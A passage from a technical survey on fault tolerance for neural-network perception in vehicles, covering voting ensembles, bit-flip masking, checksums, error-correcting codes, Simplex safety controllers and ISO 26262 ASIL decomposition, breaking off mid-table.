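Suppose two models each give a 55 percent probability to a 70 km/h limit and 45 percent to a 20 km/h limit, while the third gives 5 percent to 70 and 95 percent to 20. Majority voting picks 70, by two votes to one. Soft voting, which adds up the probabilities, picks 20, with a total of 1.85 against 1.15 for 70. Soft voting is better here only if the third model is usually right when it is confident. Delseny and colleagues warn that such scores are often poor measures of confidence, and that a network can give a very high score to an image designed to fool it.

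Gao and colleagues based the weights on how dangerous each model's mistakes were. Confusing a 30 km/h limit with an 80 km/h limit scored ten points and a minor confusion scored one. Harmless confusions, such as taking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign, scored zero. They multiplied the points for each kind of mistake by its frequency to get a risk score, and made each model's weight inversely proportional to its score. EfficientNetB0 received 0.573 of the total weight, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

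The researchers tested the rules on two random selections of about 6,300 images of German traffic signs. The table gives the results for the second.

| System | Accuracy | Severe mistakes | Minor mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 33 | 154 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.34% | 20 | 72 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.16% | 16 | 25 |
| Majority voting | 97.89% | 16 | 60 |
| Weighted voting | 98.16% | 16 | 25 |
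| Soft voting | 98.34% | 15 | 52 |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.35% | 14 | 28 |

Majority voting did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone, since the two weaker models could outvote the best one. When all three models disagreed, the system used AlexNet's answer, which probably made its results even worse. Weighted voting gave exactly the same results as EfficientNetB0. A model with more than half the total weight decides every weighted vote alone, so the other two models use computing time without affecting the result.

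Weighted soft voting did slightly better than the best single model, reducing severe mistakes from 16 to 14 here and from 17 to 11 on the first selection of images. These counts are small, and voting among these three models, which had all learned from the same images, helped far less than voting among three independent models would.

Gao and colleagues also tested the system on images with small pixel changes calculated to cause errors. The strongest kind of attack, in its milder setting, reduced AlexNet's accuracy to 46.9 percent, while weighted soft voting kept 62.2 percent. They compared the vote with AlexNet, which overstates the benefit of voting, because VGG16 alone reached 56.8 percent. The choice of voting rule made a large difference to safety, however. Weighted soft voting made 48 severe mistakes, EfficientNetB0 alone made 118, and majority voting made 338.

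### Coverage and certainty in object detection

An object detector can find one pedestrian and miss the next in the same image, so a single verdict of right or wrong for each image is too coarse. Nagao and Machida therefore compare detectors object by object, with two measures that do not depend on a voting rule. They count every real object and every false box. *Coverage* is the average share of these that at least one detector handles correctly, and *certainty* is the share that all of them handle correctly:

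coverage = 1 − average of (errors common to all detectors / all objects and false boxes)

certainty = 1 − average of (errors by any detector / all objects and false boxes)

Suppose an image shows three people. Two detectors both find the first person, only one finds the second, and neither finds the third. Coverage, the share of people found by at least one detector, is 2/3. Certainty, the share found by both, is 1/3. No vote can recover the third person, because neither detector found them. Nagao and Machida therefore reason that coverage is the highest reliability a voting rule could achieve, and certainty is the lowest.

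Earlier versions of these measures, which Machida used for image classifiers, would give zero for both in this example because neither detector handled the whole image correctly. Gao and colleagues note that Wen and Machida have also used calculations and experiments to study three-version classifiers with different models and inputs.

Nagao and Machida recorded 2,000 images in the CARLA simulator and tested all 35 possible groups of three from seven detectors. The table also gives the mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it produces more false boxes. For groups, mAP is calculated from the output of the consensus rule described earlier, which keeps a box if at least half the detectors support it.

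| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| RetinaNet alone | Not reported | Not reported | 0.588 |
| YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.869 | 0.733 | 0.494 |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.557 |
| RT-DETR, RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.942 | 0.689 | 0.571 |
| YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 |

The three YOLO detectors belong to one family and made many of the same errors. Detectors with different structures shared fewer errors. In the best group, all three were wrong together on only about 5 percent of objects and false boxes. Gottschalk and colleagues found that structure hardly mattered, but the results probably differ because these detectors differ by much more than one layer.

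High coverage did not lead to equally good results after the vote. No group of three under the consensus rule matched RetinaNet, the best of the detectors with a reported individual score. Coverage counts an object if even one detector gets it right, but a majority of three requires two, and the voter has no information about which detector is right. The affirmative rule, which keeps every box, reached at most 0.593 with three detectors. The group of four did best, partly because the consensus rule requires only two of the four to agree.

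The two measures can help engineers choose a combination of detectors before they settle on a voting rule. To extend a pair to three, Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a detector that has low certainty with both, since it then behaves differently from each. Adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD raised coverage from 0.929 to 0.947, while adding YOLOv11n raised it to 0.941. The difference is small, and all the images came from one simulated town.

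Varying the camera position helped less than varying the model. With one detector and five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but the consensus mAP fell from 0.522 to 0.374. Cameras this close together have similar views, but an object still appears in a slightly different place in each image. The study scored every camera's boxes against the objects as seen by the centre camera, which put the other cameras at a disadvantage. A real system would have to convert each box to a position on the road before voting.

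### What partial independence is worth

Dissimilar copies can be useful without being independent. Bloomfield and colleagues report that using two diverse programs typically makes a failure 10 to 100 times less likely, based on Knight and Leveson's data and a programming competition with many thousands of entries. In the table at the start of this section, that improvement corresponds to a shared part of 10 to 1 percent.

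The learned models in these experiments gained much less. Doran and Reif's mixed pair made 2.5 times fewer undetected errors than its better member, and the traffic-sign system made between 1.1 and 1.5 times fewer severe mistakes. This is probably because each program failed on a few unusual inputs due to particular bugs, while the networks tended to make mistakes on the same blurred or ambiguous images.

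A small improvement can still prevent many errors when errors are common. The city detector misses 0.06 obstacles an hour. If a second model finds 38 percent of those, as the second network did with letters, and the car brakes whenever either model reports a person, it avoids about 0.023 misses an hour, or 2,300 in 100,000 hours. Perfect protection against hardware failures at 10⁻⁵ per hour would prevent only one failure in that time. Adding the second model would also cause more false alarms, because the car would brake for the false boxes of both models.

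The benefit can also change when engineers retrain a model. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacks in computer-network traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had got right before. They call these errors "regression faults". In a car, an improved camera network might stop detecting some objects that the lidar also misses, so neither sensor would detect them. The researchers had not observed this in a vehicle, but an engineer who relies on two models to catch each other's errors would need to remeasure the errors the models share after each retraining.

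### How correlation affects testing

Redundancy also appeals to developers because it seems to make safety easier to prove. If N tests produce no failures, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below about 3/N. Showing that the failure probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure.

For a self-driving car, Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. They started from Germany's road deaths in 2019, about one for every 250 million kilometres driven. They assumed that the car must be ten times as safe as human drivers, that perception is allowed to cause half the remaining deaths, and that one image every 10 metres is enough. Even under these assumptions, which were their most favourable, labelling alone would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of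 Germany's economic output in 2019.

Two independent detectors would make the task much easier. If the system fails only when both miss a person, each detector's permitted failure probability is the square root of the system's. A developer could then show a failure probability of one in a trillion for the pair by showing one in a million for each detector. The table gives the total number of test images under the same favourable assumptions, with a separate test set for each detector. The rows for correlations of 0.25 and 0.58 apply the same formula to values the researchers measured.

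| System | Test images needed |
|---|---|
| Tested as a whole | 1.5 trillion |
| Three independent detectors | 1.5 million |
| Two independent detectors | 52 million |
| Two detectors, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Two detectors, correlation 0.25 | About 0.9 trillion |
| Two detectors, correlation 0.58 | About 2.1 trillion |

A correlation of 0.01 multiplies the number of images needed to test two detectors by about 700. Above a correlation of about 0.4, testing the detectors separately takes more images than testing the whole system, because the developer needs two test sets and slightly higher confidence in each.

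A developer who believes the correlation is low also has to prove it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly. If joint failures are extremely rare, only an extremely large test can show how rare they are. Testing each detector separately therefore saves work only if the developer has another good reason to believe the two rarely fail together.

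## Can errors be caught without a full second copy?

A second copy of the pedestrian detector repeats every calculation, including the many in which an error would do no harm. Engineers can avoid most of that work by protecting only the parts of the network where errors matter, or by checking the network's output with a much simpler test than a second run.

### Why most bit flips do no harm

In the experiments by Qutub and colleagues, more than 95 percent of single bit flips left the detector's output correct. Engineers call this masking. Either the wrong number has too little effect among thousands of others to matter, or it changes a score without pushing it past a threshold.

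The damage depends largely on which bit flips. In a floating-point number, the fraction holds the digits and the exponent sets the power of two that multiplies them. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to dominate any sum that includes it.

The harm from a bit flip also depends on the number it hits. As *TrainSDC* explains, changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the number, and changing it from 1 to 0 shrinks it. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes most trained weights, so flipping it in those numbers is especially harmful. Flipping the same bit in the number 3 makes it nearly zero, and networks usually tolerate a value near zero better than a huge one. *TrainSDC* uses this effect to protect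 training without any copy. It temporarily multiplies the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, by a power of two. This sets more of their exponent bits to 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

In several recent experiments, bit flips in the exponent did the most damage. Altenbernd and colleagues trained a language model with 60 million parameters while flipping one bit position at a time in a 32-bit register. Six positions produced "not a number" values, four measurably worsened the model, and the other 22 had no noticeable effect. All ten harmful positions were exponent bits. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) also attributes an abrupt loss of accuracy in image-recognition networks mainly to exponent bits, although its tests excluded the highest one. *TreeFI* (2026) injected 65,536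 faults into each of two bit positions in a layer of a small image classifier. In both positions, the same flip had no effect with some values and sharply reduced accuracy with others.

The damage a fault does also depends on where and when it occurs. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks. Layers that output more numbers than they take in tended to dampen errors, and layers that output fewer tended to amplify them. Faults did more damage while a model was reading its prompt or producing its first token (a word or part of a word) than later in the answer. The researchers therefore suggest a very limited form of temporal redundancy, generating only the first token twice and comparing the two results.

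Errors are not always masked, even in 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model stored in this format. Some trials ruined the model, and some individual flips could reproduce the collapse on their own.

The amount of masking measured also depends on what counts as an error. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, counted any changed token as silent data corruption, even if the answer was still right. They flipped bits in GPU instructions rather than in weights, which also let them observe crashes. None of the methods below reliably catches a crash, so a system that uses them still needs a timer.

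### Tripling only the most important weights

If some weights matter far more than others, a designer can store three copies of those and one of the rest. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, select the weights with a technique that traces a network's answer back to whatever produced it. Their method:

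1. starts at the output and passes a relevance score backwards through the network, with each unit dividing its score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions,
2. scores every weight in this way and selects the top 1 percent,
3. stores three copies of each selected weight,
4. uses the majority of the three copies whenever the network needs that weight.

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 5 and its three inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 3, 1.5 and 0.5.

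The researchers tested the image classifier AlexNet on handwritten digits. When they protected the top-ranked 1 percent of weights, injected faults lowered accuracy by at most 2 percent. When they protected the largest 1 percent instead, accuracy fell below 30 percent, and it was lower still when they protected a random 1 percent. They also measured how much extra memory each method needed to keep accuracy loss within 5 percent.

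| Weights stored three times | Extra memory, AlexNet | Extra memory, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200% | 200% |
| Largest | 21% | 16% |
| Most relevant | 1% | 1% |

These results probably overstate the protection. Soroush and colleagues' published algorithm injects faults only into the selected weights and always flips the second-highest exponent bit. In a typical weight that bit is already 1, so the flip reduces the weight to almost zero. The test therefore shows that losing the most relevant weights is harmful and that three copies prevent the loss, but not what happens when random flips enlarge some of the other 99 percent. At the study's random error rate of one bit in 10,000, the highest exponent bit would flip in about 6,000 of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights, and nearly all of those 6,000 would be unprotected.

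The method covers only stored weights. The network still runs only once, so comparing the copies won't detect a faulty multiplier or a model error. Engineers also have to select the weights again after retraining.

### Checking a multiplication with sums

Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. One matrix, A, holds the layer's inputs and another, B, holds its weights. A checksum can test the result without repeating the multiplication. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product, C, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). In the method that Kosaian and Rashmi describe, the system:

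1. adds up each column of A, which gives 4 and 6,
2. adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15,
3. multiplies these sums in pairs and adds the results: 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134,
4. adds up all the entries of C and compares: 19 + 22 + 43 + 50 = 134.

The totals match because they contain the same products, grouped differently. If a bit flip turns the 43 into 47, the entries of C add up to 138 and the check fails.

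For matrices this small, the check saves little, but the saving grows with size. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications and almost as many additions, while the check takes *n* multiplications and roughly 3*n*² additions. When *n* is 1,000, the check adds about 3 million operations to the original 2 billion, or 0.15 percent, whereas a full second run would add another 2 billion.

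Weights stay the same from image to image, so engineers can calculate the row sums of B in advance. This removes a third of the additions and can also expose damaged weights. If a bit flip later turns the weight 5 into 13, the entries of C add up to 166, but the total predicted from the stored row sums is still 134. If the system calculated the row sums from the damaged weights, the predicted total would also be 166 and the check would miss the error.

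A second set of sums can locate an error. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a row-by-row check that uses both a plain sum and a sum weighted by position. The second row of C should have a plain sum of 43 + 50 = 93 and a weighted sum of 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143. The system can predict both from A and B. With 47 in place of 43, both sums are too high by 4. Dividing the weighted difference by the plain one gives 1, so the error is in column 1, and subtracting 4 corrects it. An error of 4 in column 2 would raise the weighted sum by 8 and give a ratio of 2.

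#### What checksums miss

The basic check misses errors that cancel out, because they leave the total unchanged. For example, it passes if one entry of C is too high by 4 and another is too low by 4. Kosaian and Rashmi assume a single wrong entry because one layer runs so briefly that two transient faults are unlikely. A permanent defect may corrupt many entries, but the check would miss them only if the errors added up to exactly zero.

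Checksums work only for linear calculations, which consist of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. A network also applies simple non-linear functions between its matrix multiplications, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and these need other protection, such as duplication. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) extends checksums to attention by reordering the calculation so that the hardware can build up the expected total as it works. A checksum also can't detect a wrong input, because both totals are calculated from that input.

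Rounding can make the two floating-point totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, because they group their additions differently. The designer has to allow a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected. Integer totals match exactly on healthy hardware, so they need no tolerance.

If a transient fault caused the failed check, the system can recalculate only the affected layer, which takes much less time than rerunning the whole network.

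The extra time also depends on how the check uses the GPU. For each layer, Kosaian and Rashmi choose either one check for the whole multiplication or many small checks inside the GPU's threads, depending on whether arithmetic or memory limits the layer's speed. Compared with always using one large check, this reduced the extra time by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3.

### Checksums built into an accelerator

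Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, designed an accelerator for block floating point, a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent but each number keeps its own digits, called the mantissa. The format simplifies the arithmetic, but a bit flip in the shared exponent rescales the whole group. Ordinary checksums also work badly with it. When the researchers tried checking the final results, the format's rounding caused many false alarms.

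The accelerator's designers therefore check the parts separately. The mantissas are integers, so a checksum can test their multiplication exactly. The exponents need only an addition, which finishes long before the multiplication, so the accelerator uses the idle time to do each addition twice. It uses a different adder the second time, so that a permanent defect is less likely to give the same wrong answer both times. The circuits that convert numbers into and out of the format take up only 0.2 percent of the chip, so the designers duplicated them.

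The table compares the added running time. All the designs had the same chip area, so duplicate circuits left less room for circuits that do useful work.

| Protection | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Full duplication of the computing circuits | 20–132% |
| Repeated instructions in selected layers | 10–70% |
| Separate checks on mantissas and exponents | 3.55% (geometric mean) |

The separate checks detected more than 98 percent of errors in every configuration, always within a microsecond. In the largest configuration, a grid of 128 by 128 arithmetic units, the checks added less than 2 percent to the chip's area and about 3 percent to its power. In the smallest, a grid of 16 by 16, they added 9 to 17 percent to the area and 22 to 23 percent to the power. A small accelerator for a simple sensor would therefore benefit less than a large one in a car.

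Full duplication still gave the best protection when faults were very frequent. Zhang and colleagues injected faults only into registers and memory connections along the data path, not into every gate, and they tested the large language models in a software simulation. Their design detects errors but relies on the rest of the system to respond to them.

### Rejecting implausible values

Range limits work because the most harmful bit flips produce enormous numbers. An engineer runs the fault-free network on many images, records the largest and smallest activations in each layer, and adds a margin. In operation, the system compares every activation with these limits. It can replace an out-of-range value with zero or the nearest limit, or run the layer again.

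Suppose a layer's activations normally stay below 18 and the engineer sets the limit at 20. If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the check catches it. But flipping a different exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 1, and a flip can also turn 3 into almost zero. The check misses both errors because the results are within the limit. Each check needs only a comparison or two, whereas calculating the activation may have taken hundreds of multiplications.

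Limits can also adapt as a model changes during training. *TrainSDC* calculates a score by taking the difference between the current deviation in the model's internal values and the typical deviation so far, then dividing that difference by the normal amount of variation. It reports a fault when any processor's score exceeds a threshold.

Range limits probably help less with 8-bit integers, which cannot hold very large values. If the limits are set close to the normal range, an unusual but genuine scene, such as low sun on a wet road, may push healthy activations past them and cause the system to alter a correct calculation. Widening the limits reduces this risk but lets more errors through. Range limits are also unlikely to reveal model errors, which usually involve ordinary activations.

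### Correcting stored weights

Error-correcting codes protect data in memory by storing a few extra bits with it. To protect the four bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, a Hamming code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and puts check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit covers a different set of positions and makes the number of 1s in its set even. If the bit in position 6 flips, the checks at positions 2 and 4 fail and the one at position 1 passes. Adding the positions of the failed checks gives the position of the error, 2 + 4 = 6. One more check bit, covering the whole word, distinguishes a single flip from a double one, so the code can correct one flip and detect two.

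Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, add a rule for double flips, which the code cannot correct. They set the whole weight to zero, since the network usually works without one weight but may fail with a wildly wrong one. Their circuit takes up 47.5 percent more area, partly because they protect each 16-bit weight separately, which takes six check bits, or 37.5 percent more memory. Protecting 64 bits together takes eight check bits, or 12.5 percent more memory, but then two flips anywhere in the 64 bits could not be corrected.

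When one bit in ten was wrong, the network was more than four times as accurate with the zeroing rule as with the code alone. This result is a poor guide to normal use because, at that error rate, a 16-bit weight and its check bits contain more than two flipped bits on average, far more than even a satellite's memory would have. Raji and colleagues also tested only a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

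Designers can avoid the extra memory by storing the check bits inside the weights. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes an earlier method that replaces the least important bits of each weight with an error-correcting code for the important ones. This slightly changes every weight, but the last bits of a fraction have almost no effect on the output.

An error-correcting code covers only errors in memory, so it does not catch a mistake the multiplier makes after reading a correct weight. A detector therefore also needs protection for its arithmetic, such as the checksums that Kosaian and Rashmi and *ReaLM* both use alongside these codes.

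| Method | Fault in the arithmetic | Flipped bit in a stored weight | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective triplication of weights | No | Yes, in the selected weights | No |
| Checksums | Usually, in matrix multiplications | Only if the weight's checksum is older than the flip | No |
| Range limits | Only if a value leaves its normal range | Only if a value leaves its normal range | Rarely |
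| Error-correcting codes | No | Corrects one flip per word and detects two | No |

### A smaller network as the checker

The last column of the table is nearly empty because all four methods test whether the hardware ran the network correctly. A separate checker can also test whether the network's answer is correct, and it can be smaller than the main network.

The most obvious substitute for a full second copy is a smaller version of the detector, or the same detector in a less precise number format. An 8-bit copy of a 32-bit network needs a quarter of the memory for its weights. It can catch hardware faults if the comparison allows for rounding, but it is unlikely to catch many model errors. Doran and Reif's digit-reading networks shared most of their mistakes when they differed only in numerical precision.

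A smaller, separately trained checker would differ more from the main model, but it would also make more mistakes. If the main model is wrong on 2 percent of images and the checker on 5 percent, they must disagree on at least 3 percent. At 30 images per second, that is at least 0.9 mismatches per second, and the checker would usually be wrong.

Cano-Páez and colleagues simplify the checker's task by giving their supervising network only the scores that an image classifier assigns to the possible answers, not the image itself. The network checks whether those scores form a normal pattern. In one example, a flipped bit made a classifier classify a handwritten 5 as a 7. The score for 6 is normally the lowest when the digit is a 7, but here it was among the highest. The pattern still looked like that of a 5, which revealed the error.

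To train the supervisor, the researchers flipped bits in a classifier's weights and biases and recorded which flips changed the answer. In tests on five classifiers, the supervisors increased the number of parameters by 0.32 to 1.13 percent. They missed 4.6 to 8.6 percent of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 2.6 to 12 percent of the correct ones.

At 30 images per second, even the lowest false-alarm rate would cause a false alarm about every 1.3 seconds, so a car could not stop at each one. Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend reloading the weights after an alarm and running the classifier again. This would add 2.6 to 12 percent to the average number of runs, compared with 100 percent for a duplex, but the deadline would still have to allow time for the second run.

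The tests used only images that the healthy classifier got right, so the results measure only how well the supervisor detects hardware faults. When a healthy network confidently mistakes one object for another, its scores may still form a normal pattern. The method would also need changes to work with a detector that outputs a list of boxes.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

A checker can detect more model errors if it evaluates what the system is about to do instead of how the network reached its answer. This is the idea behind Simplex, an architecture that Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s for testing new controllers safely. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks whether a simple, well-understood controller could still keep the machine safe from its current state. If the machine is about to enter a state where the simple controller couldn't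 do that, the simple controller takes over.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested this architecture with learned controllers on a pendulum and a rover. In both, the learned controller and the safety functions ran on the same chip, in separate virtual machines. This separation protects the safety functions from software faults and many cyberattacks in the learned controller's virtual machine, but not from a failure of the whole chip.

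#### Balancing a pendulum

The pendulum stands upright on a rotating arm and falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. A neural network with 769 parameters balanced the pendulum. The simple controller multiplied four similar measurements, including the pendulum's deviation from upright, by fixed numbers.

The researchers estimated the region from which the simple controller could recover. They described it with a single number,

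xᵀPx,

where x contains the two angles and two speeds of the arm and pendulum, and P is a fixed table of numbers derived from the physics of the system. The result is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced. Below 1, the simple controller should be able to recover it. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1. The gap prevents rapid switching back and forth.

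When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again. The monitor's calculation took less than 0.4 microseconds, while the network's answer took up to 4 milliseconds to arrive, about 10,000 times as long. The monitor also checked whether a fresh answer had arrived in time, so it could catch late answers as well as wrong ones.

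The monitor checks only the current state, so a sufficiently bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would require predicting one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the safe region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

#### Driving a rover down a corridor

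The rover had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two turns. Its network used three distances from a lidar to choose the speed and direction. The safety side used the same distances to define three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

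When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safety side ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more than usual, probably because the network had never driven that fast. The limits still slowed the rover near the walls, and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

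These demonstrations did not measure how often the system fails. The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front zone because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. The safety side could only slow or stop the rover, so it could not steer around the box or find the end of the corridor.

### Catching a missed obstacle with lidar

The same approach could help with the person in a wheelchair whom every copy of the pedestrian detector misses. A checker can detect that something solid is in the car's path without recognising it as a person. Perception Simplex, an earlier design, uses a conventional program without machine learning to group lidar points into obstacles. The program stops the car if the learned system is about to drive into one.

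The geometry of the lidar allows engineers to calculate which obstacles this program is certain to detect. An obstacle at distance x must have a height of at least

y = kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the program would be certain to detect anything at least half a metre tall at a distance of 30 metres. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 79 km/h, or from about 66 km/h if half a second passes before it starts to brake. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit.

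The safety program makes the car stop too often because it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. To reduce these stops, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety program and the learned system exchange information. The learned system sends the safety program the lane positions. The safety program then brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, only releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. It can also report an obstacle that the learned planner missed, so that the planner can propose a new path. If that path is also unsafe, the car brakes.

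The researchers tested the lane information in the CARLA simulator, running each design ten times in each scene. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle just outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 collisions | No collisions, 10 routes completed |
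| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 1 route completed |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, lane information only | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 7 routes completed |

Both safety designs prevented every collision, and the lane information avoided most of the needless stops. Completed routes still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. When an obstacle blocked the lane, both safety designs could only stop the car. Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately, in another simulator with a planner that could accept new information. In that test, the car got past the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

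Using the lane information weakens the protection if lane and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose a lane error and a missed obstacle each have a 50 percent chance of causing an accident, and a lane error also has a 50 percent chance of misleading the safety program. With both errors present, the researchers' formulas give an accident probability of 75 percent for the learned system alone, 50 percent for Perception Simplex and 62.5 percent for *Synergistic Simplex*. They argue that this is acceptable because a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe. They also treat the two kinds of detection as independent, but in their test both came from the same end-to-end network, so a fault in a shared part could affect both.

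The guarantee also assumes that the lidar works and that obstacles are either still or moving away from the car. This makes it useful on a motorway with separate carriageways, but it does not cover a person who steps into the road from behind a parked van. To handle that, the safety program would have to predict where people are going, which is much harder and which developers usually do with learned models.

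## What do safety standards ask for, and what do cars and aircraft use?

The car standard ISO 26262 rates each safety requirement from ASIL A to ASIL D, depending on how severe the danger is, how often it can arise and how easily a driver could control it. Perception in a driverless car normally needs the highest rating, ASIL D. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, explains why this rating is hard to meet with neural networks. NVIDIA's Orin processor is powerful enough to run them but is certified only up to ASIL B. The microcontroller that often sits beside it, Infineon's Aurix TC397, reaches ASIL D but has no GPU and only 6.9 megabytes of working memory, compared with 32 gigabytes for the Orin computer. Engineers therefore look for ways to meet ASIL D requirements with two ASIL B processors.

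### Splitting one requirement between two elements

ISO 26262 has a rule called ASIL decomposition, which lets engineers replace one requirement with redundant ones that can have lower ratings. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each redundant requirement must achieve the safety goal by itself, and engineers must assign the requirements to sufficiently independent elements. If the elements are not independent enough, the redundant requirements keep the original rating.

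An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. QM (quality management) means that ordinary good development practice is enough. For example, the requirement to detect any person in the car's path could be split as B and B between a camera-based detector and a separately developed lidar-based detector. With D and QM, a simple conventional monitor is responsible for the whole requirement and the learned detector for none of it.

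*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by people who helped develop the standard, explains that the rule is about systematic failures, which come from design mistakes. The rule is not meant to lower hardware's rating for random failures, although engineers have applied it in ways that do not fully match this intent.

Two identical chips running the same network share every design fault, so they lack the independence that decomposition requires. They do protect against a random failure in one chip, but the standard limits random failures separately, and decomposition does not relax that limit.

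### The limit on random hardware failures

ASIL D limits safety goal violations from random hardware failures to less than one in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Stoffel gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C, though it is only a recommendation for ASIL B. ASIL A has no limit.

Suppose two ASIL B processors form a duplex, and each produces a dangerous wrong output 10⁻⁷ times per hour. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail during a ten-hour drive is (10⁻⁶)², or 10⁻¹². That averages 10⁻¹³ per hour, far below the limit. But if a fraction β of the failures corrupts both outputs in the same way, the comparator misses them, and the rate of undetected failures is about β × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

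| Share of failures common to both processors (β) | Undetected failures per hour | Below the ASIL D limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹³ | Yes |
| 1% | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | No, exactly at the limit |
| 12.5% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | No |

The last row uses the share that Drago and colleagues assumed in their comparison of highway pilots. The real figure may be lower, because not every shared cause produces matching errors, but the calculation shows how important it is to separate the processors' power, clocks and memory.

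Detected failures can also be dangerous if the car cannot always stop safely. One or other of the two processors fails about 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. If 15 percent of the resulting emergency stops go wrong, as in Drago and colleagues' basic model, those stops alone cause 3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous events per hour, three times the limit. The car would need a more reliable way to stop, or another computer to keep driving.

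A system can meet the ASIL D limit and still miss every person in a wheelchair, because the limit concerns how often chips fail. That depends on things like ageing and radiation, not on the training images. ISO (2018) states that the part of the standard containing the decomposition rule does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the risk that a system performs too poorly even without a fault.

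### The Karlsruhe system: two chips and a third on demand

Stoffel built a system in which two Orin computers run the same program and a third computer helps only after a disagreement. It works as follows:

1. Each of the two computers processes the image and reduces its output to a hash, a 128-bit number that serves as a fingerprint.
2. A voter on each computer compares the two hashes, and the system continues if they match.
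3. If they differ, the third computer wakes its own copy of the program, which is already in memory but paused. It works through stored recent images until it reaches the disputed one.
4. The computer whose hash differs from the other two stops its program. The third computer takes its place until the program has restarted.

The third computer can serve as a backup for many different programs, so the car does not need a complete third channel.

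Stoffel tested the system with a neural network that measures the distance to the lane markings on either side. The first test ran on a bench with recorded images, and the second ran in a Freightliner Cascadia heavy long-haul truck with two cameras mounted 2.5 centimetres apart. Each test covered 1,000 images at about three or four per second and included one deliberate fault.

| Step | Test bench | Truck |
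|---|---|---|
| Comparing results in normal operation, on average | 4–6 ms | 8–14 ms |
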